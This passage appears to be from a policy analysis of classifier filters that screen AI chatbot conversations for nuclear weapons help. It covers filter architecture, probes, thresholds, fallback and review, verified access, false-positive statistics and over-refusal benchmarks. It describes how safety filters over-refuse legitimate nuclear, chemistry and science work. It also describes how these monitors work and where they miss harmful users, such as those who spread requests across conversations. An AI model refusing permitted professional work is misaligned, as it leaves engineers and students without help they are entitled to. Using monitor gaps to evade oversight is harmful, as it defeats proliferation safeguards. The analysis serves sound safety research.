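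Nuclear answers make this prediction difficult, since a lecture and a dangerous set of instructions might open with the same textbook paragraph. A filter trained in the simplest way would learn to give that paragraph a middling score, because half the examples that began with it became harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by giving more weight in training to the positions where the filter is most confident of harm, so the shared opening can keep a low score. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one alarming word, such as "critical" in a reactor engineer's question, doesn't cause a flag by itself.

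### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more harmless ones. For example, Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype mainly to withstand attack, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Its rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers then wrote a longer list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. With these changes, a filter covering the same four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. A separate filter for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

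The researchers chose the chemical filter's thresholds by searching for the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits. The false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and by at most five percentage points on a set of questions designed to provoke over-refusal. The limit for single questions from WildChat was 5%.

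None of these limits applied specifically to chemists, and the researchers acknowledge that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Nuclear users could fare worse because there are so few of them. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned a nuclear subject, a filter that blocked all of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, and the company would probably not notice. To protect these users, the company would have to set a separate limit on false positives in nuclear coursework, licensing documents and medical physics.

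### What the filter reads

Sharma and colleagues used one filter for the user's question and another for the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried a single filter that checks the answer together with the question, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. They compared four systems.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Share of live traffic refused |
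|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap first filter, then a better one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe of the model's own computations, then a filter | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading both together roughly halved refusals and halved the rate at which testers found serious failures. That is good news for civilian users, because these two goals often conflict. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems protected different Claude models.

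Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop from 0.073% in their own table is a fairer measure of progress, because the 2025 figure came from a different filter with different rules. All four systems in the table used rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each rate combines refusals across these categories, so the rates don't show how often nuclear engineers were refused.

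According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the conversation, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. This could matter a great deal in the nuclear industry, where people work from very long documents. One passage about fuel in a safety report might trigger a nuclear filter that checks files, even if the user only asked for a summary of the maintenance schedule.

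### Matching the topic or judging the help

A filter can look for a subject or for dangerous assistance, and a subject is easier to detect. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a biology safeguard whose first tier is a fast model that decides "whether or not the content is related to biology". Only content that is related to biology goes on to a second check, which uses more compute.

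A filter that blocked every nuclear topic it recognized would be useless for civilian work. It would work much better as a first stage, where a question about radiotherapy would only get a second check. This would take little compute, because few conversations would need the second check. That check would still have to make the difficult judgment of how much an answer would help someone build a weapon.

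### One stage or two

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a compute-heavy filter on all of them is wasteful. In Cunningham and colleagues' third system, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

Their final system replaces the first filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. For one example model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, and the system combined the two raw scores:

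final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, reports Anthropic's estimate that this kind of system adds roughly 1% to computing costs. That fits the other published numbers. If the older system added about 23.7%, as Sharma and colleagues measured, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, which is a drawback for handling nuclear questions. A second check should correct many of those mistakes, but a company that used the probe alone to save money would wrongly flag more requests from scientists.

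Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combines the stages a little differently. Its system has two thresholds for the probe's score and uses a more compute-intensive language model only when the score falls between them. Widening the gap between the thresholds takes more compute but gives more of the doubtful cases a careful reading. Google's researchers also measured false positives on "hard negatives", harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Coursework on reprocessing would be an obvious hard negative for a nuclear filter.

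### What happens after a flag

A company can respond to a flag in several ways, and the choice affects civilian users about as much as the filter's accuracy does.

The mildest response is only to log the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, scoring live traffic without blocking any of it. Logging lets a company find false positives before they block legitimate questions, but a dangerous answer still reaches the user.

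Review adds a second judgment, by a person or another program. Anthropic passes conversations flagged by its nuclear filter to a tool that summarizes several of them together, and says the added context cleared some that were only about news events. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reasons about content before judging it, separately from the reply to avoid delaying it. The user may therefore receive the answer before the review is finished.

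When certain filters flag a request to Opus 5 or 5.5, fallback reruns it on an older, less capable model. Claude tells the user and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on the older model unless the user switches back. If they do, the flagged request may trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

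Anthropic lists four categories of filter for these models: cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation, which here means extracting the model's internal reasoning. The list has no nuclear category. For nuclear questions, falling back to the older model makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that model lacks, such as planning a long technical project. It would help much less with a dangerous fact that both models learned from the same public sources. The older model would be perfectly adequate for most students.

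Anthropic refuses distillation requests, with no fallback. Suspending the account also stops later questions, but a mistaken suspension could lock an engineer out for weeks over one badly worded request. A company would be wise to have a person read the conversation before suspending anyone.

A company can use one filter for all these responses. It might log conversations with a moderately high score, use fallback above a higher threshold, and refuse only when the score indicates near certainty. It could also consider who is asking. Anthropic says it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards to reduce wrongful blocks, but it doesn't specify the signals.

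### One simulation request from three users

Suppose three people ask a model to help fix a reactor simulation that keeps stopping with an error. The first is a student with a textbook exercise. The second is a utility engineer who attaches files from a plant's safety analysis. The third is anonymous and asked earlier in the same conversation for help getting material for a bomb. The table gives the likely result for each design, based on judgment rather than testing.

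| What the filter judges | Student | Utility engineer | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest question only | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Answer only | Passes | Might be flagged for technical detail | Same as the engineer |
| Whole conversation | Passes | Probably passes | Flagged |
| Topic only | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Topic first, then the help sought in the whole conversation | Passes the second check | Probably passes the second check | Flagged |

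The first two designs can't distinguish the engineer from the anonymous user, because the two differ in the earlier question. The topic filter blocks the anonymous user but also blocks the other two. Only the designs that read the whole conversation get all three roughly right, and they do so only because the user mentioned a bomb. Someone with the same aim who didn't mention one would look much like the engineer.

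If the anonymous user had asked about the bomb a week earlier in a separate conversation, none of these filters would detect it. A reviewer who looked at several conversations from one account might notice it, even without knowing who the user is, because the reviewer needs to know only that both questions came from the same account.

The company's choice of response matters most for flagged requests. If the company only logs them, the anonymous user gets help with the simulation. Falling back to an older model might not prevent this, since an older model can often fix a broken program, so refusal and a prompt review look better for this user. Logging looks better for the engineer because it would not interrupt their work, while a fallback after a false positive would be a nuisance and a refusal might hold up a safety calculation.

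### The civilians who need answers

The nuclear industry has moved quickly from trying out AI to relying on it. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a company that makes AI tools for nuclear power, announced an assistant called NIVA for plants across North America. Staff can ask it questions in plain language and search records of past operating problems at other plants. A troubleshooting feature is in development. NIVA's users include Constellation, an energy company with 26 reactors.

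Plant staff routinely discuss broken valves and unexpected readings, and they describe them in much more detail than a student would. A filter that treats detail as suspicious will therefore tend to affect the most experienced users first. Atomic Canyon built NIVA on its own FERMI models, so a filter on a general-purpose model would affect NIVA only if NIVA also used that model.

License applicants produce very long documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which a department team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page license application in one day. The department says this work normally takes a team four to six weeks. If a filter stopped the model on page 150, the applicant would lose much of the time saved and might have trouble finding the passage that triggered the filter.

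FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the regulator's internal chatbot, SimplifAI, runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using the agency's own documents. An NRC inspector might ask it how a plant protects its special nuclear material, a question that would sound like preparation for a theft if it came from a stranger.

Some requests will come from software rather than a person. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) describes a project at the University of Wyoming and the Idaho National Laboratory that studies how heat moves through nuclear fuel. A language model will link existing simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors. The project's requests may consist largely of numbers and program output, so a filter that relies on conversational context, such as a student explaining an assignment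 or an engineer mentioning an employer, would have very little information to use.

Medical physicists have an easier time in some respects, because most questions about scans and radiation doses don't resemble weapons work, though questions about isotope production can. Students ask about a wide range of topics, often imprecisely, and many want to know how bombs work without wanting to build one. A filter should let them learn the general principles and the history.

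Arms-control and IAEA safeguards analysts are the hardest group to accommodate. Their job is to imagine how a country might divert material or hide a plant, so their honest questions can look like a proliferator's. They also have a growing choice of AI tools. *DOE Opens Its Checkbook for SMRs; Plans to Spend $800M* (Yurman) includes a headline reporting that the IAEA signed an agreement with Atomic Canyon for AI software. Better training examples would help analysts with questions about treaties and inspection methods, but not much with requests to assess a particular route to a weapon, because an accurate assessment would also help a proliferator.

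### Verified access

For users like these, a company can check who is asking instead of guessing from the text. Anthropic does this for biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets verified organizations use its most capable models for their own research and development. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards for these organizations as more permissive for biology-related work.

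Safeguards can change while the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is available only through trusted access programs.

OpenAI's biology programs give a better idea of what a company might check. OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organization, and a research purpose that fits its mission. It also considers their biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse.

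A nuclear version could copy much of this. Some checks would be easier, because the NRC already licenses power plants and other facilities that hold special nuclear material. A company could confirm that an applicant works for a license holder and that the work fits the license. Instead of biosafety, it could review how the applicant's organization protects sensitive information and controls who uses the account.

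It would also have to check nationality and location, because Part 810 may treat detailed help to a foreign engineer as an export. Verified access would at least give the company the facts it needs to apply those rules, facts that an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. The company might then have less excuse for not applying them.

A security clearance would be a poor basis for giving someone a looser filter, because clearances let people see secrets, and secrets shouldn't be discussed with an ordinary commercial model. A sensible program would relax the filter for borderline questions but still block help with weapon design for everyone, including professional weapon designers.

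Verifying identity would do little to stop an engineer in a state weapons program, who may have a real degree, a real employer and a letter from a government ministry. The company would also have to judge the organization and the country, perhaps with government help. A dishonest employee at a trustworthy utility is a smaller version of the same problem, and a reason to keep monitoring verified accounts.

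Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* describes verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences, and the OpenAI programs above are for biology. None is designed for nuclear work, although a company could have private arrangements with a utility or laboratory. Demand for a nuclear verification program may also be low so far. Anthropic described its nuclear filter as monitoring a percentage of Claude traffic, and engineers whose questions still get answered have no reason to apply for an exemption. That would change if a company began blocking gray-zone questions.

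Even then, verification would work mainly for organizations. A utility can apply and wait for approval, but a student with a problem set due tomorrow or a patient who wants to understand a scan will not do that, so they depend on how well the public filter works.

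## How well do the filters separate weapons questions from civilian ones?

Most of the public evidence on how accurate nuclear filters are comes from one test, which Anthropic ran with the NNSA and announced in August 2025. Anthropic reports that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. But the test was small, and its invented prompts were easier to classify than real conversations. Outside researchers have measured how often AI models refuse harmless questions, but few of those questions were about nuclear subjects.

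### What the three percentages imply

FedScoop reported that there were more than 300 prompts, but neither it nor Anthropic says how many were harmful and how many were harmless. The published percentages allow a rough estimate, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

The filter had no false positives, so all its errors were misses. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8/5.2). A test of 300 prompts would have about 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones, though these counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded. The smallest tests above 300 prompts that fit the reported percentages have 12 misses and 312 to 319 prompts, of which 79 to 90 are harmless.

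For civilian users, the number of harmless prompts in the test matters most. A filter that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts may still make some on the next thousand. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it gets all 81 right is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 3.6% with 95% confidence, but can't distinguish between lower rates.

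If a reactor engineer had 20 work conversations a day with a model, a filter with a 3.6% false-positive rate would wrongly flag one about every day and a half. At 0.1%, it would flag one about every ten working weeks.

Even the 3.6% ceiling is valid only if the harmless prompts were a fair sample of what civilians ask. They were developed from the NNSA's examples, so many may have been variations on a few themes, and 81 similar prompts provide less evidence than 81 unrelated ones. If later rounds of testing reused earlier prompts, the final score would also be somewhat too high.

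The gray zone is a bigger concern, because a filter could do very well on questions about radiotherapy and still wrongly flag many questions from fuel chemists. Anthropic has not published how many of the harmless prompts, if any, dealt with subjects such as reprocessing or reactor simulation. If ten of them did, and the filter classified all ten correctly, its false-positive rate on gray-zone questions could still be as high as 26%.

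The detection rate is more certain because the test had more harmful prompts than benign ones. With 12 misses in about 230 prompts, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 91% to 97%. The rate applies to single exchanges, and a real weapons effort would need many. If misses were independent, a user who asked two harmful questions would escape detection on both only about 0.3% of the time. Misses probably aren't independent, though, because a filter that misses one carefully worded technical question is likely to miss the next one from the same person. Anthropic has not described the prompts its filter missed, so it is unclear whether the misses were random or involved a particular kind of request.

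The 96.2% accuracy figure in the headlines is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate on this test, and one that flagged nothing would be more than 99% accurate on real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests, uses a measure that avoids this problem:

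refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, whatever the mix of prompts. If a flag counts as a refusal, Anthropic's filter scored 1 + 0.948 − 1, or 0.948. With a false-positive rate of 3.6%, it would still have scored 0.912, only slightly lower. The measure weights the two error rates equally, but when harmful conversations are very rare, a small false-positive rate can produce far more errors than a small miss rate.

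### The effect of rarity

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations with a model are harmful. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare but not how rare. A filter with a 94.8% detection rate would flag about 95 of the 100. If it also flagged 0.1% of the other 999,900, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, and only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

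The table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 95 | 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The first row is too pessimistic because the 3.6% ceiling comes from prompts about nuclear subjects, and a nuclear filter should almost never flag recipes or tax questions. If 5,000 of the million conversations were about nuclear subjects, and the filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless ones, there would be about 176 false flags. About a third of all flags would then be correct, provided the filter flagged none of the other 995,000 conversations. Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for non-nuclear conversations, and even a tiny rate would matter across so many.

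A second check improves these numbers considerably. Suppose the filter produces 95 true flags and 1,000 false ones, and a reviewer then clears 95% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. That leaves about 90 true flags and 50 false ones, so nearly two-thirds are correct. However, the reviewer also dismisses about five of the harmful conversations that the filter caught.

A company that blocked every flagged conversation without a second check would interrupt 1,000 legitimate conversations to stop 95 harmful ones. It might accept that because nuclear weapons are so destructive, but the interruptions would mostly affect the small group of people who work with nuclear technology.

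A few hundred prompts are too few to measure rates this low. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no errors, and to show that it is below 0.001%, about 300,000. A company can use its own traffic instead. Almost all of its conversations are harmless, so the share that the filter flags is an upper limit, or very nearly so, on the false-positive rate. Anthropic could publish that share without revealing anything about its users or the NNSA's indicators.

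### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic describes the filter's use on live traffic as experimental. It says the filter still performed well, although real conversations were more complex and surprising than the test prompts, and supports this with two examples.

The filter flagged news conversations about events in the Middle East that had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's grouped review later cleared them. These false positives show that the filter's actual false-positive rate is above zero and that the test had missed a common kind of harmless conversation. Anthropic concludes that the gray areas in real conversations are hard to capture with synthetic prompts.

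These errors also clustered, because one event led many people to ask similar questions. A false-positive rate measured in a quiet month would have understated the problem. An accident at a power station could cause a larger cluster, with journalists, worried neighbors and engineers at similar plants all asking detailed questions in the same week.

Grouped review works well for this kind of mistake because dozens of conversations about the same headlines provide context for one another. It may help less when a fuel chemist asks a question that nobody else is asking. Anthropic does not report how the review handled technical conversations.

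In the second example, Anthropic's own red-teamers were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, and the filter flagged their prompts. The testers did not know the filter was running, so they could not have chosen prompts to suit it, which makes this more convincing than a demonstration. But deliberately concerning prompts are probably among the easier ones to detect, and Anthropic does not report how many the testers tried or whether the filter missed any.

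Anthropic's announcement gives no example of an outside user caught seeking help with a weapon. There may have been no such cases, or the company may have preferred not to discuss them. So the announcement doesn't show how the filter performs against someone trying to avoid attention.

Misses are much harder to count than false positives, because nobody looks at the conversations a filter passes. In the illustration with a million conversations, the filter would miss about five harmful ones. A person checking unflagged conversations at random would have to read almost 200,000, on average, to find one. Planting test conversations in live traffic and counting how many the filter catches is far more practical, and is roughly what the red-teamers did by accident.

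Anthropic's announcement leaves out several numbers that an outsider would need to judge the filter:

- how many harmful and harmless test prompts there were, and how many concerned gray-zone subjects;
- how many rounds of testing there were, and whether each used new prompts;
- what share of traffic the filter monitored, and how much of it the filter flagged;
- how many of those flags reviewers judged to be correct.

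Some press coverage made the filter sound broader than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said it could block "concerning" conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors." Anthropic described the filter as monitoring conversations rather than blocking them, and it listed nuclear energy among the benign subjects. A filter that blocked conversations about building reactors would have failed at its main purpose, which was to separate weapons questions from civilian ones.

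### What outside tests cover

The filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA only flags conversations, and outsiders can't see those flags. They can count a model's refusals, which are useful evidence about how civilian users fare but not about the filter's accuracy.

The most relevant tests pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such pairs on national security and public safety. The paper came from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts using only unclassified information. Of the pairs, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and 47 of these are radiological or nuclear.

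On average, the 26 models refused 4.32% of the harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, 21.8%, and also gave the least harmful answers to the harmful prompts. In general, models that refused more of the harmless prompts gave less help with the harmful ones, though some newer models did fairly well on both.

Knight and colleagues give separate results on the 180 weapons pairs for five open-weight models. Each model refused between zero and eight of the harmless prompts (0% to 4.44%), and four of the five refused at most three. Even if all of those four models' refusals were on nuclear prompts, each would have answered at least 44 of the 47 harmless nuclear prompts. These results are encouraging, but they reflect the training of five models from 2024 and early 2025, without any separate filter.

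*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Korean, with 1,235 pairs, 77 of them radiological or nuclear. More than half of the pairs came from the original FORTRESS collection, so the two tests are not independent. The table compares the sample sizes with the estimate for Anthropic's test. Its last column gives the highest refusal or false-positive rate compatible with a perfect score on the nuclear prompts.

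| Test | Harmless prompts | Of these, radiological or nuclear | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and NNSA | About 81 (estimate) | Probably all | 3.6% |
| FORTRESS, public set | 500 | 47 | 6.2% |
| ROK-FORTRESS | 1,235 | 77 | 3.8% |

Neither outside test is large enough to show much about nuclear users, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has limited coverage of narrow subjects. A greater limitation is that the harmless prompts mostly ask for historical or educational information. In the one nuclear example that Lee and colleagues print, the user has heard about a homemade bomb factory in a friend's neighborhood and asks what regulations prevent such things. Only a very badly calibrated model would refuse this question, and a model that answered it might still refuse to help a utility engineer with a fuel calculation.

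The Korean results raise a concern for nuclear users outside the English-speaking world. Lee and colleagues found that models refused prompts more often when they were translated into Korean, and that the refusal rate roughly doubled for some harmless prompts. They suggest that some models treat the language itself as a sign of risk. Their main results do not report nuclear prompts separately, but South Korea has a large nuclear industry, and its engineers presumably ask many of their questions in Korean.

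Refusal rates on harmless prompts can also change quickly from one model to the next. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public leaderboard that includes additional private prompts, reports rates of 21.07% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.52% for Claude Opus 4. The leaderboard has risk scores for later models, such as Meta's Muse Spark, but its refusal rates stop at models from mid-2025.

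Most other research on over-refusal is more general. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) took some of its harmful prompts from FORTRESS but its harmless ones from five general collections, including OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts likely to provoke a refusal. *Forbidden Science* (2025) points out that OR-Bench has more than 80,000 prompts in ten categories, none of which is dual-use science, and calls refused scientific questions a neglected eleventh category. A model could therefore do well on all the usual tests and still refuse many of a reactor physicist's legitimate questions.

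### Nuclear engineering benchmarks

Tests of what models know about nuclear engineering are another possible source of evidence. They use the kind of question that professionals ask, which the over-refusal tests lack. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) used language models to write questions and answers from the text of technical documents, then compared several popular models on those questions. The paper describes earlier work on nuclear engineering benchmarks as limited.

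Such a benchmark measures competence, and its score can hide refusals. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, the other 20% could be wrong answers, refusals or a mixture. To measure over-refusal as well, researchers would have to count refusals separately and test the version of the model that the public uses, with its filters on.

Filters can block a great deal of ordinary science when a company sets them cautiously, and independent testers can measure this. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined score was 93.18% when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5's filters had flagged, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. The filters screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering,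 but not for nuclear subjects, so the result does not show how filters would treat nuclear questions.

### Reports from users

Anthropic acknowledges that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may occasionally affect legitimate questions. It also warns customers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* that the filters may flag normal content. Neither statement gives a rate or singles out nuclear work. User complaints could provide some of the missing evidence.

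A search for reports from 2025 and 2026 found no documented case of a filter wrongly blocking a nuclear engineer, medical physicist or student. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Users would never notice a filter that only monitors. When a filter blocks something, the user may not learn which subject triggered it. The Sonnet 4.5 page, for example, describes the filters for all four kinds of weapon together. Nuclear professionals are also a small group, and many would probably rephrase the question or switch to another model before complaining publicly.

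A utility or university could collect better evidence fairly easily by asking its staff to record every refusal for a few months, along with the total number of questions they asked. Without the total, even a long list of refusals wouldn't show how often the problem occurs.

### What an adequate test would include

A better test would start with harmless prompts from reactor operators, fuel chemists, medical physicists, licensing staff, students and IAEA safeguards analysts. Each group could contribute questions from an ordinary week, with anything confidential removed. The company should not see these prompts while it is building the filter. If the filter wrongly flagged none of about 300 prompts from a group, that would be enough to show that its false-positive rate for that group was below 1%.

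The test should include whole conversations and long documents. FORTRESS uses single prompts, which are easier to write and score, but a filter that allows each page of a safety report on its own might still flag the complete document. The test should also cover several languages.

Experts may disagree about whether gray-zone items are harmful. For these items, it would be more honest to report how expert opinion divided and how often the filter flagged each item than to label each one harmful or harmless. For example, a fuel-cycle question that nine out of ten experts would answer differs from one that splits them evenly.

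Experts may agree more if they answer narrow questions. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 when two people assigned criteria to broad categories of harm, and 0.87 when people checked models' answers against specific yes-or-no questions. The tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a nuclear expert could probably answer "Does this go beyond a general description of the process?" more consistently than "Is this dangerous?"

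Lee and colleagues' instructions to their red-teamers also included a middle category, "somewhat harmful," whose examples include identifying legitimate suppliers of items that also have illicit uses. A nuclear plant's purchasing department might ask for the same information. The category helps describe such requests, but someone still has to decide whether the filter should allow them.

For each prompt, the testers should record whether the user received a full answer, a refusal, or an answer from a fallback model. The company would have to report whether the filter flagged the conversation without telling the user. How testers count refusals can greatly change the result. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly rejected 0% of the harmless sequences excluding the cases it refused to handle, and 37.6% including them. The study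 reports both figures with uncertainty ranges, and a nuclear test should do the same.

The harmful prompts would have to stay private, and the NNSA might have to write and score some of them in a classified setting. The harmless prompts could mostly be public, since they would be ordinary civilian questions. Independent researchers could then run the harmless prompts on any model that blocks or refuses, and repeat the test whenever a company changed its filters. If a filter only flags prompts without blocking them, the researchers would need the company to share the flags or let an outside auditor see them.

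## Does formal classification make nuclear filtering easier than biological filtering?

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and in June 2026 Anthropic released a model whose biology filter blocked almost every biology question. Nobody appears to have reported a nuclear filter that blocks so much. Classification does seem to help the builders of nuclear filters, mainly because it produced an agency full of people who had already sorted nuclear information by sensitivity. But it also stops those people from sharing much of what they know, and nuclear filtering would probably be easier than biological filtering even if no nuclear information were secret.

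### What classification gives a filter builder

Someone building a nuclear filter can start from the statutory definition of Restricted Data. It is far too broad to serve as a blocking rule, but it indicates which subjects need attention. One department also administers the definition, so Anthropic could get its risk indicators from a single agency.

Companies cannot freely read the classification guides, but the guides may help indirectly. The officials who write and apply them have decades of practice in deciding where a general description becomes a sensitive detail. People with this experience ought to write better indicators than people without it and disagree less about borderline prompts. This is an inference, since Anthropic has not published how often the agency's reviewers agreed with one another.

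The published presumptions help a developer decide what to allow, because they clear most civilian subjects. A developer whose filter allows questions about nuclear medicine can cite a federal rule. In biology, a developer has to rely more on its own judgment about what to allow.

### How the US oversees dangerous biology

For most fields of science, the basic US policy on research openness is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, agencies should leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and should use classification rather than a weaker restriction when national security requires control. The directive covers both physics and biology, but it makes an exception for restrictions set by statute. The Atomic Energy Act contains such restrictions, and biology has no comparable statute. The government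 can classify its own work on biological defense, but a university biologist's discovery is not "born secret", meaning classified automatically from the moment it is made.

The rules on biology mostly govern organisms and experiments. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins. Federal oversight of risky research also used to depend on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

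The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) replaced that approach with one based on risk. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To meet the definition, a project must be capable of seriously harming society and must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still receive federal funding, but an independent body has to review it first.

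The change from lists to outcomes helps filter designers. A filter based on a list of pathogens would flag a history student who asked about anthrax and miss a dangerous but unlisted organism. The seven outcomes describe what someone is trying to do, which is closer to what a filter needs to recognize. A company could easily copy them into its filter's rules, but its engineers would then have to decide which of the many experiments that alter a microbe could seriously harm society, a judgment the policy leaves to experts.

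The researchers themselves make the initial judgment and attest to it in writing. If they think a project may meet the definition, they assess the risks with a committee at their institution. The national review body then considers projects that an agency wants to fund, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers attested that the definition did not apply. The table compares this system with the nuclear one.

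| | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| What the main rules cover | Information, even if a private person produces it | Listed organisms and federally funded experiments |
| Who is in charge | The Energy Department | Several agencies, with one shared review body |
| How reviewers decide | They match a document to a classification guide | They assess the likely outcomes of a project |
| What is open | Areas on a published list, unless officials decide otherwise | Almost everything |

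Biology could develop something like classification guides over time. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details, and a long series of these reports might show developers where experts draw the line. Agencies also had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

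The policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms, lets a project's safety plan limit how scientists share results, and suggests that journals review risky manuscripts more strictly. But these controls are either conditions of federal grants or only advice, so they don't bind an AI company that answers a stranger's question. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, a preparedness office in the health department, says the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

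The policy also does not restrict most AI work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless the research involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, rather than impose a ban. A nuclear weapon design could be Restricted Data before anyone built anything, so the two sets of rules treat equivalent work very differently.

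NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing laboratory safety guidelines on genetically altered material with a policy that covers all biohazards. That could make laboratories safer, but it would not specify which questions an AI developer should block.

### Proposals to control biological data

Several proposals from 2026 would bring biology somewhat closer to the nuclear system by restricting data or software. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) suggests that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could make easier to misuse. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions.

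*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes governing newly created data by sorting datasets into five levels, according to how much they could add to dangerous abilities in AI models. It argues that computing power and coding skills are now so widely available that data may be one of the more effective things left to control.

Other proposals deal with access more generally. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, would base access on how risky a tool is and whether the user has a legitimate need for it. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access to US biological data, partly to make the data more useful, because it is now scattered across systems that don't work well together.

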